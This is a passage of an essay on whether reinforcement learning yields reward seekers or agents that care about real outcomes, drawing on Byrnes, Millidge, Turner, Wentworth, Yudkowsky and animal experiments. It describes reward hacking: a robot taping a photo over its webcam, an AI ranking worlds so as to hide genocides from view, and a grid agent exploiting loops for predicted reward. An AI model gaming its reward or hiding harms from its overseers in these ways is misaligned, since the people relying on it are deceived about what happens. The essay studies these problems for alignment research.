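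The proponent admitted that his explanations felt contorted, and he counted the example of sacrifice as about one bit of evidence against his view that selection does not favour caring. He had estimated a probability of 0.2 that people would care about the world even if RL usually produced reward seekers. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises that probability to one third. The fact that people care could then multiply the odds that RL does not usually produce reward seekers by at most 3, which would take someone from 50% to at most 75%. That is still a much larger update than the sceptic would allow.

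The sceptic's figure of 0.8 seems hard to justify by selection for parental sacrifice alone. Such selection could explain why a mother would die for her children, but not why the person with the two buttons wants to spare a rabbit or why a mathematician wants a real proof, since neither gains descendants by caring about what really happens. Evolution may have made the brain judge every plan by the person's present wants because this was simpler than a special arrangement for children. In that case, the commenter would be right that the tendency is inherited. But if learning from reward produces the same tendency by default, as Byrnes believes, evolution would only have had to add the drives that direct it towards children.

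## How can an innate reward refer to something outside the body?

Even an inherited tendency to love whatever child one has is hard to explain. A mother's genes shape her brain before the child exists, and her brain later learns about the child only through her senses. If innate drives respond only to the senses and the condition of the body, how could they make her want the child to be safe, rather than just want to see a child who looks safe?

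### Webcams and ghosts

Engineers have the same problem when they train machines, because they calculate a system's rewards or losses (measures of error) from data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses the problem in item 19 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that this kind of training can teach a system to pursue a pattern in its data, but that nobody knows how to make it pursue a particular thing in the world that the data comes from.

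A robot that gets a reward whenever a webcam shows a tidy kitchen could tape a photograph of one over the lens. A better learner would not solve this problem, because whatever picture the designer chooses to reward, some possible world would produce that picture and still be deadly. Yudkowsky accepts that people want particular things in their surroundings, at least in part, but he treats this as an accident that nobody knows how to produce on purpose.

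Turner and Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, see people as a working example of learners who come to want things beyond their own senses. If children regularly grow up with such wants, something in how they learn must produce them, and researchers can study it. Turner objects that "evolution did it" explains how a mechanism got there but not how it works. A defender of their approach compared it to building aeroplanes, since the Wright brothers did not have to repeat the evolution of birds before they could fly.

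This is a good reason to think the problem has a solution, but Yudkowsky's claim was that nobody knows one. A designer also has to choose the target in advance, whereas a child only has to end up wanting something real.

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, thinks it is unclear even what it means for a want to be about something in the world. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. He ranks worlds where he sees mass graves low, and the AI concludes that he prefers genocides to be kept out of the news. He wanted the AI to improve the world, but it has learned to improve how things look to him.

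But Wentworth cannot define what he wants without using his own picture of the world, because people care about trees, friends and happiness rather than atoms or the light that hits their eyes. Trees and friends are latent variables, which a person infers from sense data and never observes directly. Some latent variables may match nothing real. A man who wants ghosts to be happy wants them to really be happy, so a comforting illusion would not satisfy him, but it is hard to say what would if ghosts do not exist.

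"Reference" covers two separate things. A person has to form a concept that matches something outside her, and she has to value the thing the concept stands for, not just the sights and feelings that usually accompany it. Prediction can explain much of the first, since a concept of trees helps her anticipate what she will see in the next field. The man who wants happy ghosts does the second without the first, because he values something beyond his own experience although his concept matches nothing. An explanation of caring therefore has to show how such concepts acquire value, and how innate drives can influence which ones do.

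### Concepts that form after birth

Genes cannot attach a reward directly to the concept of a daughter, according to Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). The concept forms through learning, and nobody could predict which neurons will represent it. An AI designer who wants to reward a network for believing that there are many trees faces the same obstacle, because she cannot write a program before training that will find the concept of a tree in the trained network.

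Genes could wire a reward to the concept of a person if that concept formed in roughly the same place in every brain. Turner argues that such a circuit can't be the only reason people care about each other, because people born blind also care about others, even though their brains develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to a fixed location would connect to the wrong neurons in their brains. Turner estimated a less than 4% chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people, and later revised the estimate to 8% and then to 3%.

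His list of things that no innate circuit could detect includes thoughts about wireheading and about whether something is real or simulated. If he is right, people cannot have inherited a specific aversion to stimulating their own reward systems, or a specific preference for reality over Nozick's experience machine. That would rule out the most direct special mechanism.

Turner makes an exception for simple sensory cues. Nerve fibres from the eye enter the brain at predictable places, so genes could build a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to reward.

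A commenter on the essay thinks genes have much wider access than this. Even creatures without brains find food, avoid danger and reproduce, so evolution had built elaborate circuits for regulating the body long before the cortex appeared. The newer parts of the brain receive signals from these circuits and learn to predict them. Merely thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon causes the old circuits to prepare the body to fight or run. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits but asked for evidence that genes can access abstract concepts through them.

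### A crude detector and a learned predictor

Byrnes's account in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* shows how an innate circuit could respond to thoughts about something that it has no means of representing. Take a girl who is learning to play cricket:

1. Her brainstem has a simple sensory system of its own, which includes the superior colliculus and works alongside the cortex. When something rushes towards her face, this system makes her flinch.
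2. Another circuit, in a region such as the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch. It receives signals from the rest of the brain, including her growing model of the world, and each flinch corrects it. Soon the sight of a ball leaving a bat is enough to set it off.
3. Her captain asks her to stand close to the batter. She pictures herself there, and the predictor forecasts a flinch, though nothing is moving.
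4. The hypothalamus and brainstem receive this forecast along with perhaps dozens of others, such as whether she is about to salivate, laugh or cringe. They combine the forecasts by a fairly simple innate rule, and the idea of standing there produces a negative reward.

Genes only had to connect the predictor to the brainstem, which are both in predictable places. Learning determined which thoughts would activate the predictor, so no gene had to locate the concept of a cricket ball.

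Byrnes describes the innate rule in words, but a simple version of it would be

reward for a thought = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Here each *a* is a learned forecast, such as how likely the plan is to end in a flinch or a mouthful of food. Each *w* is a weight that the innate circuits set according to the body's state. The weight on food is positive when she is hungry and negative when she has eaten too much.

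This is an example of what Byrnes later called non-behaviorist reward, in which two agents can do the same thing, with the same result, and receive different rewards because they are thinking different things. If two girls stand equally still on the cricket field, one picturing the ball and the other picturing her tea, only the first gets the negative reward. Machine-learning engineers usually write reward functions that score states and actions. Their closest equivalent to rewarding thoughts is penalising a network's weights or internal activity, which is much cruder.

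Textbook RL also distinguishes reward, which comes from the world, from the learner's prediction of it. In Byrnes's version, the reward itself combines learned and unlearned information. In his example of the salty cracker, the forecast of salt is learned, but information about the need for salt comes directly from the body.

An agent that gets rewards for its thoughts might settle for daydreams. Hunger limits this, because imagined food leaves the stomach empty, and a forecast that keeps failing should weaken. But a predictor's accuracy depends on the signal that corrects it. Real flinches correct the girl's forecasts about cricket balls, but she has no sense organ that registers whether a famine on another continent has ended.

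Yudkowsky's argument about webcams still applies to the innate detector, since a film of an approaching ball might trigger it. The predictor is less limited because it can use concepts of balls and bats, which predict flinches better than raw images do. Whether the girl comes to dislike fast balls or just the sensation of flinching depends on credit assignment, as it did for the agent with the button and the wire.

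### The lever that meant salt

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an animal can want something it has only ever found unpleasant. A metal lever came out of the wall of a rat's cage with a sound such as a tone, and then a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Rats normally react to such water with disgust. A squirt of sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

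One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the signals of a salt shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it at once, then sniffed, nibbled and pressed it, though they had not tasted salt since the injections. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third, so the drugs had not simply made them approach levers in general. Near the end of the salt lever's appearances, most also licked the way rats do when they taste something pleasant.

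Later that day the experimenters gave the rats the strong salt solution after the lever appeared, and the rats now seemed to like it. But tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. Five days later, with their salt levels back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the solution since the test.

The temporal-difference rule cannot produce this behaviour. Suppose a squirt of salty water gives a reward of −1 to a normal rat and +1 to a rat that is short of salt, and the learning rate is 0.2. After 50 squirts the lever's value is almost exactly −1, and a shortage of salt does not change it. The rat would have to taste the water four times while short of salt before the value rose above zero. The rule also fails after the rats recover. On the test day they saw the lever ten times alone and then ten times with salt, which under the rule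 should have left the lever with a value of about 0.9.

A rat that had learned to forecast salt, and multiplied the forecast by its current need, would do much better:

| When the rat sees the lever | Temporal-difference value | Forecast × need | What the rats did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the injections | −1 | 1 × −1 = −1 | Avoided it |
| First time after the injections | −1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Approached it |
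| After recovery | 0.9 | 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 | Partly returned to avoiding it |

*Reward Bases* (2024) applies this idea to temporal-difference learning. Its model learns a separate value for each type of reward, weights those values by need, and reproduces the rats' sudden change.

Robinson and Berridge used only about a dozen rats in the main test, and they think earlier experience with the sugar lever may have helped make a lever attractive to the rats. But other experiments support the same conclusion. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes earlier experiments in which researchers gave rats sour or bitter drinks mixed with salt. When the rats later ran short of salt, they sought out the sour or bitter taste by itself. These rats had not tasted salt during the shortage either.

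The rats wanted a lever that had only ever come before something disgusting. The simplest account of learning from reward, in which things become attractive only after they have come before a reward, is therefore wrong. But the rats' desire still depended on an innate appetite for salt and on what they had learned about the lever. A safer claim is that animals want both things that have been rewarding and things they expect to satisfy a currently active innate drive.

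The result also complicates the argument about untried drugs. Unlike a current-function agent, people cannot use their present reward function to score every state they can imagine, but the rats seem to have done something close to this for salt. The commenter who argued with Byrnes could take this as evidence that understanding alone can create a desire. Byrnes can again reply that the rats were predicting a taste, not the reward signal itself. If that difference matters, people should find a drug more tempting when told that it feels like warmth and relief from pain than when told what it does to dopamine neurons.

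Robinson and Berridge suggest that in addiction, drugs or lasting changes in the brain's sensitivity can act on the same circuits as the salt shortage did. A reminder of an already pleasant drug would then produce a stronger craving than the remembered pleasure would explain. This would affect people who had tried the drug, not those who had only read about it.

### What a chick follows

A rat can taste salt without learning what salt is, but a newly hatched chick has to follow one particular hen, whose appearance its genes cannot specify. A commenter on Turner's essay explains how an innate detector could still lead the chick to her. The detector responds to something like a large moving object that stays nearby, which is nearly always a parent. During a short period early in life, the chick learns what this object looks like in detail, and afterwards follows only its real parents or a very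 good imitation. If the chick meets a person or a glider during that period, it may follow that instead.

The commenter calls this "proxy matching". A simple innate circuit stands in for the target until a learned circuit takes over. Human infants may do something similar, since their primitive face detectors could help them learn the general form of a person. Childhood familiarity may also stand in for kinship. People tend not to feel sexual attraction to those they grew up with, but this inhibition often fails between relatives who grew up apart.

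Turner's argument allows for a detector that responds to what the chick sees, so he does not count imprinting as a counterexample. He asks what detectable sign could reliably indicate a thought such as "someone is cheating me". Anger has physical signs, but he finds it implausible that detecting them could explain why people care so consistently about punishing cheats.

Researchers can also be too quick to call a behaviour innate. Chicks peck soon after they hatch, and Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, attributed this to innate forces. His critic Lehrman cited research by Kuo that traced the pecking to movements the embryo makes in the egg. Another commenter on Turner's essay gives a human example. Some psychologists used to think that people had an innate fear of snakes and spiders, but newer research suggests that people notice such shapes more readily, which gives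 them more chances to learn the fear.

Still, imprinting shows how little an innate circuit needs to specify. The chick becomes attached to one particular thing, and if that is a glider, the chick follows it and stops looking for a hen. A mother's love for her daughter could begin similarly, with innate responses to a small face or a cry, although concern for other people may need further circuits.

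Another participant in the discussion pointed out that imprinting might work in either of two ways. The detector might mark the chick's learned concept of its mother as a goal that guides its decisions. Or the detector might only trigger a reward, and ordinary RL would then teach the chick to approach whatever sets off the detector. The first would be a learning method that textbook RL lacks, while the second only adds an unusual part to the reward function. The participant expected both to happen in animals. An experimenter might tell them apart by disabling the detector after the chick has imprinted. If the chick was following its mother only for the reward, it should gradually stop.

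### Goals as set points

The explanations so far start from reward and try to derive goals from it. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), start from goals instead. They point out that a program playing a video game receives its score through a special channel, but animals in nature receive no such score. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations whose value the animal has to work out for itself. They call this the reward paradox.

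They propose that animals have set points, which are desired levels of things such as food and water, much as a thermostat has a target temperature. If δ is the distance between an animal's current state and its set points, then

reward = δ before − δ after

If a rat is at its set point, a squirt of salt that takes it one unit above increases the distance from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1. If the rat is three units short, the same squirt reduces the distance from 3 to 2, so the reward is 1. This matches the change that Robinson and Berridge observed. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses the same approach, adding a measure of distance from the set point to an otherwise traditional RL agent. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* presents another model of this type, which approaches or avoids salt depending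 on its concentration.

The formula also shows which need an animal should meet first. An animal that is two units short of food and four short of water is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 units, from its set points. One unit of water would give it a reward of 0.87 and one unit of food a reward of 0.35, so it should drink first.

Juechems and Summerfield think people acquire further set points as they learn, such as for financial security or moral worth. A student who decides to become a lawyer then chooses actions that bring her closer to that goal, without having to compare the rewards of every possible career. They cite taxi drivers who tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful.

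In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people collected lions and elephants for a virtual zoo. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how well each choice evened up the numbers of the two animals, regardless of the total. But the zoo's earnings depended on whichever animal it had fewer of, so participants had a financial reason to keep the numbers even. The result does not show that people would adopt equal numbers as a set point without that reason.

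If Juechems and Summerfield are right, a mother already has the goal that her daughter be safe, and reward measures her progress towards that goal rather than being the reason she has it. This would make caring about the world less surprising, but the distance in the formula depends on the animal's internal state, which it updates from its observations. False news that the daughter was safe would therefore reduce the distance as much as true news. To explain why the mother would refuse a comforting lie, we have to add that she judges a plan by what she now believes would happen to her daughter under it.

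Juechems and Summerfield also have to explain where the goals come from. If people choose goals for their rewards, and rewards only measure progress towards goals, the explanation is circular. Thirst avoids this problem because its set point is presumably innate, but a wish to climb a mountain is not innate. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people may build complex goals out of simpler needs, or pick them up from friends and advertisements, but they admit that they do not know how this happens. They also accept that pleasure has its own influence, since people sneak an extra bite of dessert when already full.

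### Special algorithm or special content

The salt experiment is strong evidence against plain temporal-difference learning, but much weaker evidence against RL in general. Models that reproduce the result still learn from experience which cues lead to which outcomes, but can also revalue those outcomes when the body's needs change. A planner with a model of the world could do the same if it had access to its current needs. This is a special algorithm only if "RL" is restricted to the simplest textbook algorithms.

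Non-behaviorist reward is a larger departure, because the reward depends partly on the learner's own forecasts. Even so, the learner could use the same rules to learn from the reward once it arrives. The reward function and its connections to the rest of the brain are unusual, but the learning algorithm is fairly ordinary, so this is mainly special content. Imprinting would be an exception if the chick's detector marks goals directly.

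The innate content may also be small compared with what people learn. In a discussion of *The heritability of human values*, a commenter guessed that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. The commenter was comparing some 25,000 genes with about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Genes are not lines of code, so the numbers mean little, but the chick's detector is an example of the same imbalance.

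Innate content of this type does not guarantee that an animal cares about the world. A rat short of salt might be just as content with a drug that imitated the taste and blocked the body's signals of shortage, but Robinson and Berridge did not offer their rats a choice between salt and such a drug.

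## Does caring about other people need circuits of its own?

A rat can taste salt, and its body registers when it needs more. But nobody has a sense organ for another person's pain. A mother who hears from hundreds of miles away that her daughter has broken an arm feels nothing in her own arm. If she learns from reward, something in her brain must turn the news into a negative reward.

Beren Millidge, who works on AI and neuroscience, thinks that general learning can make people care about others without dedicated circuits. He argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) that a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will also respond to other people's joys and pains. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) that further learning would soon remove these responses, so people who keep them must have innate social drives.

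"Empathy" here means being moved by another person's feelings, not just understanding them. A torturer may be very good at imagining what his victim feels without being moved by it. Neither man thinks understanding needs a special mechanism, because anyone who learns to predict the world will learn to predict the people in it.

### How one's own rewards might spread to others

Millidge's explanation has four steps:

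1. The cortex learns a detailed model of the world from the senses. It represents each situation as a pattern of activity across a great many neurons.
2. A person experiences only a tiny fraction of all possible situations, so her brain needs a reward model to predict the rest from the patterns in her cortex.
3. An efficient model of the world does not store every idea twice, once for oneself and once for other people. The pattern for a punch in the stomach is therefore much the same whoever receives it.
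4. The reward model makes similar predictions for similar patterns. Once it has learned that a punch is bad for her, it also predicts something bad when she sees a stranger take one.

She will then make plans that spare the stranger, although all her innate drives are about herself. Millidge calls this a misgeneralisation, an error in the reward model that happens to produce kindness. He thinks the circuits that predict bodily reactions, such as the cricketer's flinch, misgeneralise in the same way, which is why people wince when they see an injury.

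If Millidge is right, people should feel more empathy for those who resemble them. He cites evidence that people empathise more with their own group, and more with species closely related to ours. Batson's observers also helped Elaine more readily when she shared their interests. Empathy should also be common among mammals and birds, since their brains have the same general design.

Millidge accepts that evolution has altered this basic response, often by suppressing it. He describes a brain-imaging study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. Both groups initially responded to people on both sides, but then responded less to the other side and more to their own. He thinks the suppression must be learned, because genes cannot specify in advance who the enemy will be.

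### Tofu and feta

Byrnes argues that similar patterns need not lead to similar feelings. Tofu and feta look alike, but adults who like tofu don't come to like feta as a result. A child who has eaten only tofu might look forward to her first piece of feta, but her expectations will change as soon as she tastes it. In the same way, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy watching someone else get one. But she feels no touch when she watches, so her reward model will correct the mistake, and Byrnes doubts that the effect would last five minutes.

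The Rescorla-Wagner rule, used earlier for the button and the wire, shows how the correction works. Suppose that a baby's own hugs bring a reward of 1 and have two cues, "hug" and "me". With a learning rate of 0.5, each cue gets a value of 0.5. Someone else's hug has the cues "hug" and "other", and brings no reward. The baby now alternates between watching a hug and receiving one:

| Hugs she has watched so far | Reward she expects from watching the next one |
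|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.008 |

She still values her own hugs, but the cue "other" acquires a negative value that cancels the value of "hug". A lower learning rate would slow this down without changing the result. It doesn't matter how much the two situations have in common, as long as she can tell them apart.

*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* proposes an even closer connection between self and other. It suggests that our ancestors evolved circuits for modelling other apes and later used them to model themselves, so thinking about someone else's emotion activates the same circuits people use to recognize their own. This could make the two emotions harder to tell apart, but a person who knows which of them received the hug can still use that as a cue.

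Adults do have empathy, so either the correction fails or something else sustains their empathy. In the discussion of Millidge's essay, a commenter argued that because watching someone eat chocolate never puts the taste in one's own mouth, learning should remove any pleasure in watching. Another participant thought this does happen with chocolate. Seeing someone punched in the stomach is a better example, because it still makes many adults cringe. But people who saw this every day might stop cringing, either because their predictions had improved or because they had learned to direct their attention elsewhere.

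Byrnes's argument is strongest for pleasant feelings. A learner who expected to taste chocolate when watching others eat it would seek them out and soon discover the mistake. A mistaken prediction of pain could last longer, because a learner who avoids something never finds out that it was harmless. If a rat expects to suffer when its neighbour gets an electric shock, and so never touches the lever that causes the shock, nothing will correct its expectation. But people cannot always avoid seeing others suffer. A nurse sees suffering every day without feeling the pain herself, and if her concern were only a mistaken prediction, she should soon lose it completely.

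Byrnes allows one exception, that evolution may have built something to prevent the correction. He says Millidge gave roughly this response to his criticism, but vaguely. One suggestion in the discussion was that the brain might send the prediction error to another region, which would check whether the other person was a friend or an enemy and then produce a real reward or punishment. Byrnes thinks innate social circuits may use the overlap between ideas about oneself and ideas about others.

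The two men therefore agree more than their essays' titles suggest. Both think that learning supplies shared concepts and that evolution has built on them. They disagree about how much concern would remain without the innate part. The calculation above favours Byrnes, because it suggests that almost none would remain.

### A circuit for sympathy

Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that could do the innate part of the work. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) describes it roughly as follows:

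1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to simple signs of a person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that means that a person is present.
2. A learned predictor comes to switch on the same signal when someone merely thinks of a person.
3. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws attention away from the state of her own body.
4. During this gap, the feelings that her cortex represents are the ones she attributes to the other person. Her innate circuits can therefore treat them as the other person's feelings and not her own.
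5. The circuits produce a reward or a punishment that depends on those feelings.

Byrnes thinks the brain also adjusts how fast the predictors learn at such moments. This could prevent the correction that removed the baby's pleasure in other people's hugs.

He describes the last step in words, but a simple version would be

reward = f × a × e

Here *e* is the feeling she attributes to the other person, positive if pleasant and negative if not. The arousal *a* is how strongly her body reacts to the person, which reflects how important the person seems. The factor *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A friend's pain is therefore punishing, an enemy's pain is rewarding, and the pain of someone who seems unimportant has little effect.

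*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) divides these rewards into four kinds, according to whether the other person is a friend and whether she is thinking about you:

| | She is not thinking about you | She is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want her to be happy | Approval: you want her to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want her to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight with her |

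Malice can count as caring about the world, just as kindness can. In the discussion of Millidge's essay, one commenter imagined that Alice had stolen his kettle and then burned her fingers on it. He would be pleased even if she was alone at the time and nobody ever saw her again. His pleasure would depend on how Alice felt, not on anything she might do in front of him.

The mechanism requires the reward function to respond to thoughts, and Byrnes explains why using the example of a spider. A person can have an innate circuit that detects a spider in front of her, but not one that detects a spider behind her back. If only her value function connected the two situations, she would fear the hidden spider at first, then learn that no punishment followed. She could feel better by closing her eyes. If the thought of the spider itself produces a real punishment, her fear will last. In his account,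 sympathy works the same way, so a mother's distress about her injured daughter does not fade when the daughter is out of sight.

However, the mother's reward depends on how she thinks her daughter is doing, and she may be wrong. Sympathy can even give people a reason to look away from suffering, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, unimportant or an enemy. Byrnes finds this avoidance easy to explain and thinks the real puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people like to see themselves as compassionate, that anxiety involuntarily draws their attention to the friend, and that other drives such as love may contribute.

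Sympathy alone would also give people a reason to put an unhappy friend into Nozick's experience machine against her will. Byrnes thinks the drive for approval usually prevents this. A sympathy circuit therefore explains why someone cares how other people feel, but not why she wants them to have real lives or would refuse a comforting lie about them.

### Wanting to be liked and admired

Byrnes used to treat the wish to be liked as a separate innate drive but now attributes it to the same circuit as sympathy. The circuit responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about you. As a result, wanting a friend to feel pleasure becomes wanting her to feel pleasure when she thinks about you.

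Byrnes uses this to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. For example, a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores what 40-year-olds think. Imagining approval also brings a little reward, and he guesses that some people do this thousands of times a day without noticing. Someone who could cheat without being caught may still feel reluctant, because the thought of a friend's disapproval is unpleasant even if the friend will never know. He compares this to feeling nervous while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, though he expects the reluctance to be weak in some cases.

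Byrnes's account suggests why friends who want admiration rarely just agree to admire each other all day without doing anything admirable. Such an agreement would be a social form of wireheading. Each friend is rewarded by the belief that the other really feels admiration, and people cannot produce that feeling on request. Compliments exchanged by agreement are poor evidence of it. The friends have also spent years receiving approval for particular things, such as being honest or skateboarding well. According to the theory of credit assignment described earlier, they should have come to want those things for their own sake.

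This answer is only partly reassuring, because people do take shortcuts to approval when the flattery is convincing enough. Byrnes thinks that powerful people surround themselves with flatterers because it feels nice, and that people drift away from friends who disapprove of their interests. He has also suggested that everyone might become addicted to flattering digital friends.

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, but he calls his specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies are hypothetical. Five months after publishing the proposal, he wrote in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody yet knew how the social part of the human reward function works.

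### Learning from a caregiver's praise

Children also receive a lot of praise and correction, which might teach them to care about others without a circuit for sympathy. But their parents are not always there to praise them, and an RL agent normally stops doing things that no longer bring reward.

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studied this problem with an agent on a grid of 25 squares. The agent lost 0.045 in reward for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 when it reached a green square. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds. If we ignore discounting, a four-step walk to the green square was worth 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 before the caregiver left and −0.18 afterwards, and an ordinary RL agent soon stopped going there.

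Another agent had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. Once she had left, the agent used those predictions as its reward:

reward = −(cost of moving) + (caregiver's reward if she is present, otherwise predicted reward)

This agent reached the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed. It could also learn to get around five obstacles after meeting only one during the caregiver's lessons. In another version, the agent could move a boulder to let a second player reach the square, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player got there. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that the agent internalised this helpful behaviour too.

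The model shows how someone could go on helping when nobody is watching, without an innate interest in the person she helps. But it assumes that people find praise rewarding, which is a social drive. The predicted rewards also last only because the extra network stops learning when the caregiver leaves. If the network had treated the caregiver's absence as zero reward, it would have unlearned the caregiver's values, just as the baby unlearned her pleasure in other people's hugs. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner have therefore built in something like the protection from correction that Byrnes thinks evolution must have provided.

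The agent can also learn the wrong behaviour. When the extra network was trained on only a twelfth of the usual data, the agent found loops that earned it more predicted reward, and it reached the green square less often. Similarly, a child who had internalised her parents' praise badly might learn to do things that make her feel helpful but don't help anyone.

A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* proposed that children could learn kindness without an innate liking for praise. Small children depend on other people, so kindness brings them food and comfort, and it continues to bring benefits in almost every setting they encounter later. Byrnes replied that people readily drop habits when their situation changes, so someone who was kind only for the benefits would stop when betrayal brought greater ones. He gave the example of driving, which he was not allowed to do as a child but started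 doing without hesitation when he was old enough.

Another commenter thought that useful rules become moral principles, which people then follow even when doing so is somewhat against their interests. This makes them easier to trust, since someone who thinks stealing is wrong is less likely to steal than someone who thinks it is usually unwise. Byrnes objected that many useful rules never become moral. Using a bookmark is nearly always a good idea, but people don't feel guilty when they forget to. He thinks that people moralise the behaviour that others will judge them for, because they have an innate drive to win approval. The commenter answered that people moralise what others have taught them to see in moral terms. But this doesn't explain why children come to care so much more about such lessons than about advice on bookmarks.

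In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the common theory that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for rules. She argues that cultural evolution explains the evidence better. Her criticism concerns specialised machinery for norms, so people could still inherit a more general liking for approval.

### Fish, mice and rats

Joshua McGraw, Donsuk Lee and Justin Wood (2024) tested how much social behaviour general learning can produce. They raised simulated fish in virtual tanks that imitated the conditions real fish had grown up in. The simulated fish learned by RL and were rewarded for curiosity, which in such systems usually means for finding things the learner cannot yet predict. Like the real fish, they came to swim in groups and prefer members of their own group to outsiders.

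The simulated fish sought each other out without a built-in social drive, so the same behavior in animals isn't enough to show that they have a dedicated circuit for it. But a fish can prefer familiar companions without caring what happens to them. It may find other fish more interesting than anything else in the tank. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that general reinforcement learning can explain sociability than that it can explain concern for others.

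Mice seem to have dedicated circuits that regulate their need for company. Ding Liu and colleagues (2025) found that some groups of neurons in the hypothalamus become active when a mouse is isolated, and others when it rejoins its companions. The first groups drive the mouse to seek contact, and the others signal that it has had enough. The need for company therefore works rather like hunger, with a set point of the kind Juechems and Summerfield describe. *Social drives 1* cites this research as evidence for a separate loneliness circuit.

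Liu's results are good evidence that genes specify some social rewards. The mice needed touch to satisfy the drive, though, so it may be a need for contact rather than concern for the other mouse. A lonely mouse could want company without caring much which mouse is there or how that mouse is doing.

Some rodent behaviour looks more like concern. Millidge cites studies in which rats would not pull a lever for food if it also gave another rat a painful shock. Rats that saw another rat receive shocks also became more sensitive to pain. In a 2011 experiment, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason found that rats learned to open containers to free a trapped cagemate, but did not open empty ones. They kept freeing the cagemate even when it came out into a separate space they could not enter.

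Both Millidge and Byrnes can explain these results. A rat that has squealed in pain might have learned to associate squeals with pain, or it might innately dislike the sound. In either case, it might spare its neighbour only to avoid the noise. One commenter on Millidge's essay thought that it matters how much the rat loses by its behaviour. A rat loses little by flinching at another's pain, so learning may not remove the flinch. Giving up food is a larger loss, and ordinary learning should remove such a mistake unless something innate supports it. This argument favours Byrnes, although a rat that avoids the lever also misses the experience that would correct the mistake.

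Bartal's later work shows that rats learn whom to help. In 2014 she and her colleagues reported that rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain, but not strangers of their own. Apparently the rats had no innate ability to recognize their own strain. Learning can determine the target of an innate response, as it does for the chick that follows a glider. The result counts slightly against the idea that empathy depends on resemblance, since these rats helped the strain they resembled less. A defender of that idea could reply that a rat doesn't know what it looks like and may think of itself as similar to the animals it grew up with.

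### Understanding without concern

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of guilt and of concern for others. Some people with it are intelligent and good at working out what others think and want. Byrnes points out that intelligent sociopaths, as he calls them, can pass tests of whether they understand another person's false beliefs. They also learn from rewards, but other people's suffering does not move them much. General intelligence and an accurate understanding of other minds are therefore not enough to produce concern.

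Psychopaths' lack of empathy does not prove that they lack a circuit dedicated to sympathy. Millidge replies that psychopathy involves much more than missing empathy. People with the disorder often have blunted emotions, take dangerous risks and learn poorly from punishment, and their amygdala tends to be unusually inactive. He concludes that their reward models are faulty in general, so they have less to extend to other people.

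Byrnes prefers an explanation based on low arousal. In the formula for sympathy, a small value of *a* makes every social reward small, whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. He thinks arousal does not multiply most other drives, such as hunger, so they should be normal. His explanation also covers the weak drive for approval. The psychologist Martha Stout considers appeals for pity a warning sign of sociopathy. Byrnes suggests most people dislike making such appeals because they want others to admire them, while a person without that drive can appeal for pity whenever it works.

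If Millidge is right, someone with little empathy should also learn unusually badly about things that don't involve other people, such as food, money or pain, whereas if Byrnes is right, they should learn normally about at least some of these. The poor learning from punishment that Millidge mentions fits his view better, but it does not rule out Byrnes's, because low arousal might also make a threat less frightening.

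Upbringing may matter as well. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* claimed that many psychopaths learned antisocial behaviour in abusive homes, where kindness was not rewarded, and that many behave well in stable surroundings with clear social feedback. Byrnes would expect the good behaviour in either case, since a person without sympathy can still see that cruelty has consequences. He says that psychologists who try to teach such people to care have accidentally taught them to fake empathy better. If he is right, these people are like an agent in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid that gets no reward from the caregiver's praise. The agent might work out what she wanted, but it would have no reason to keep doing it after she left.

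## Is caring about something more than desiring it?

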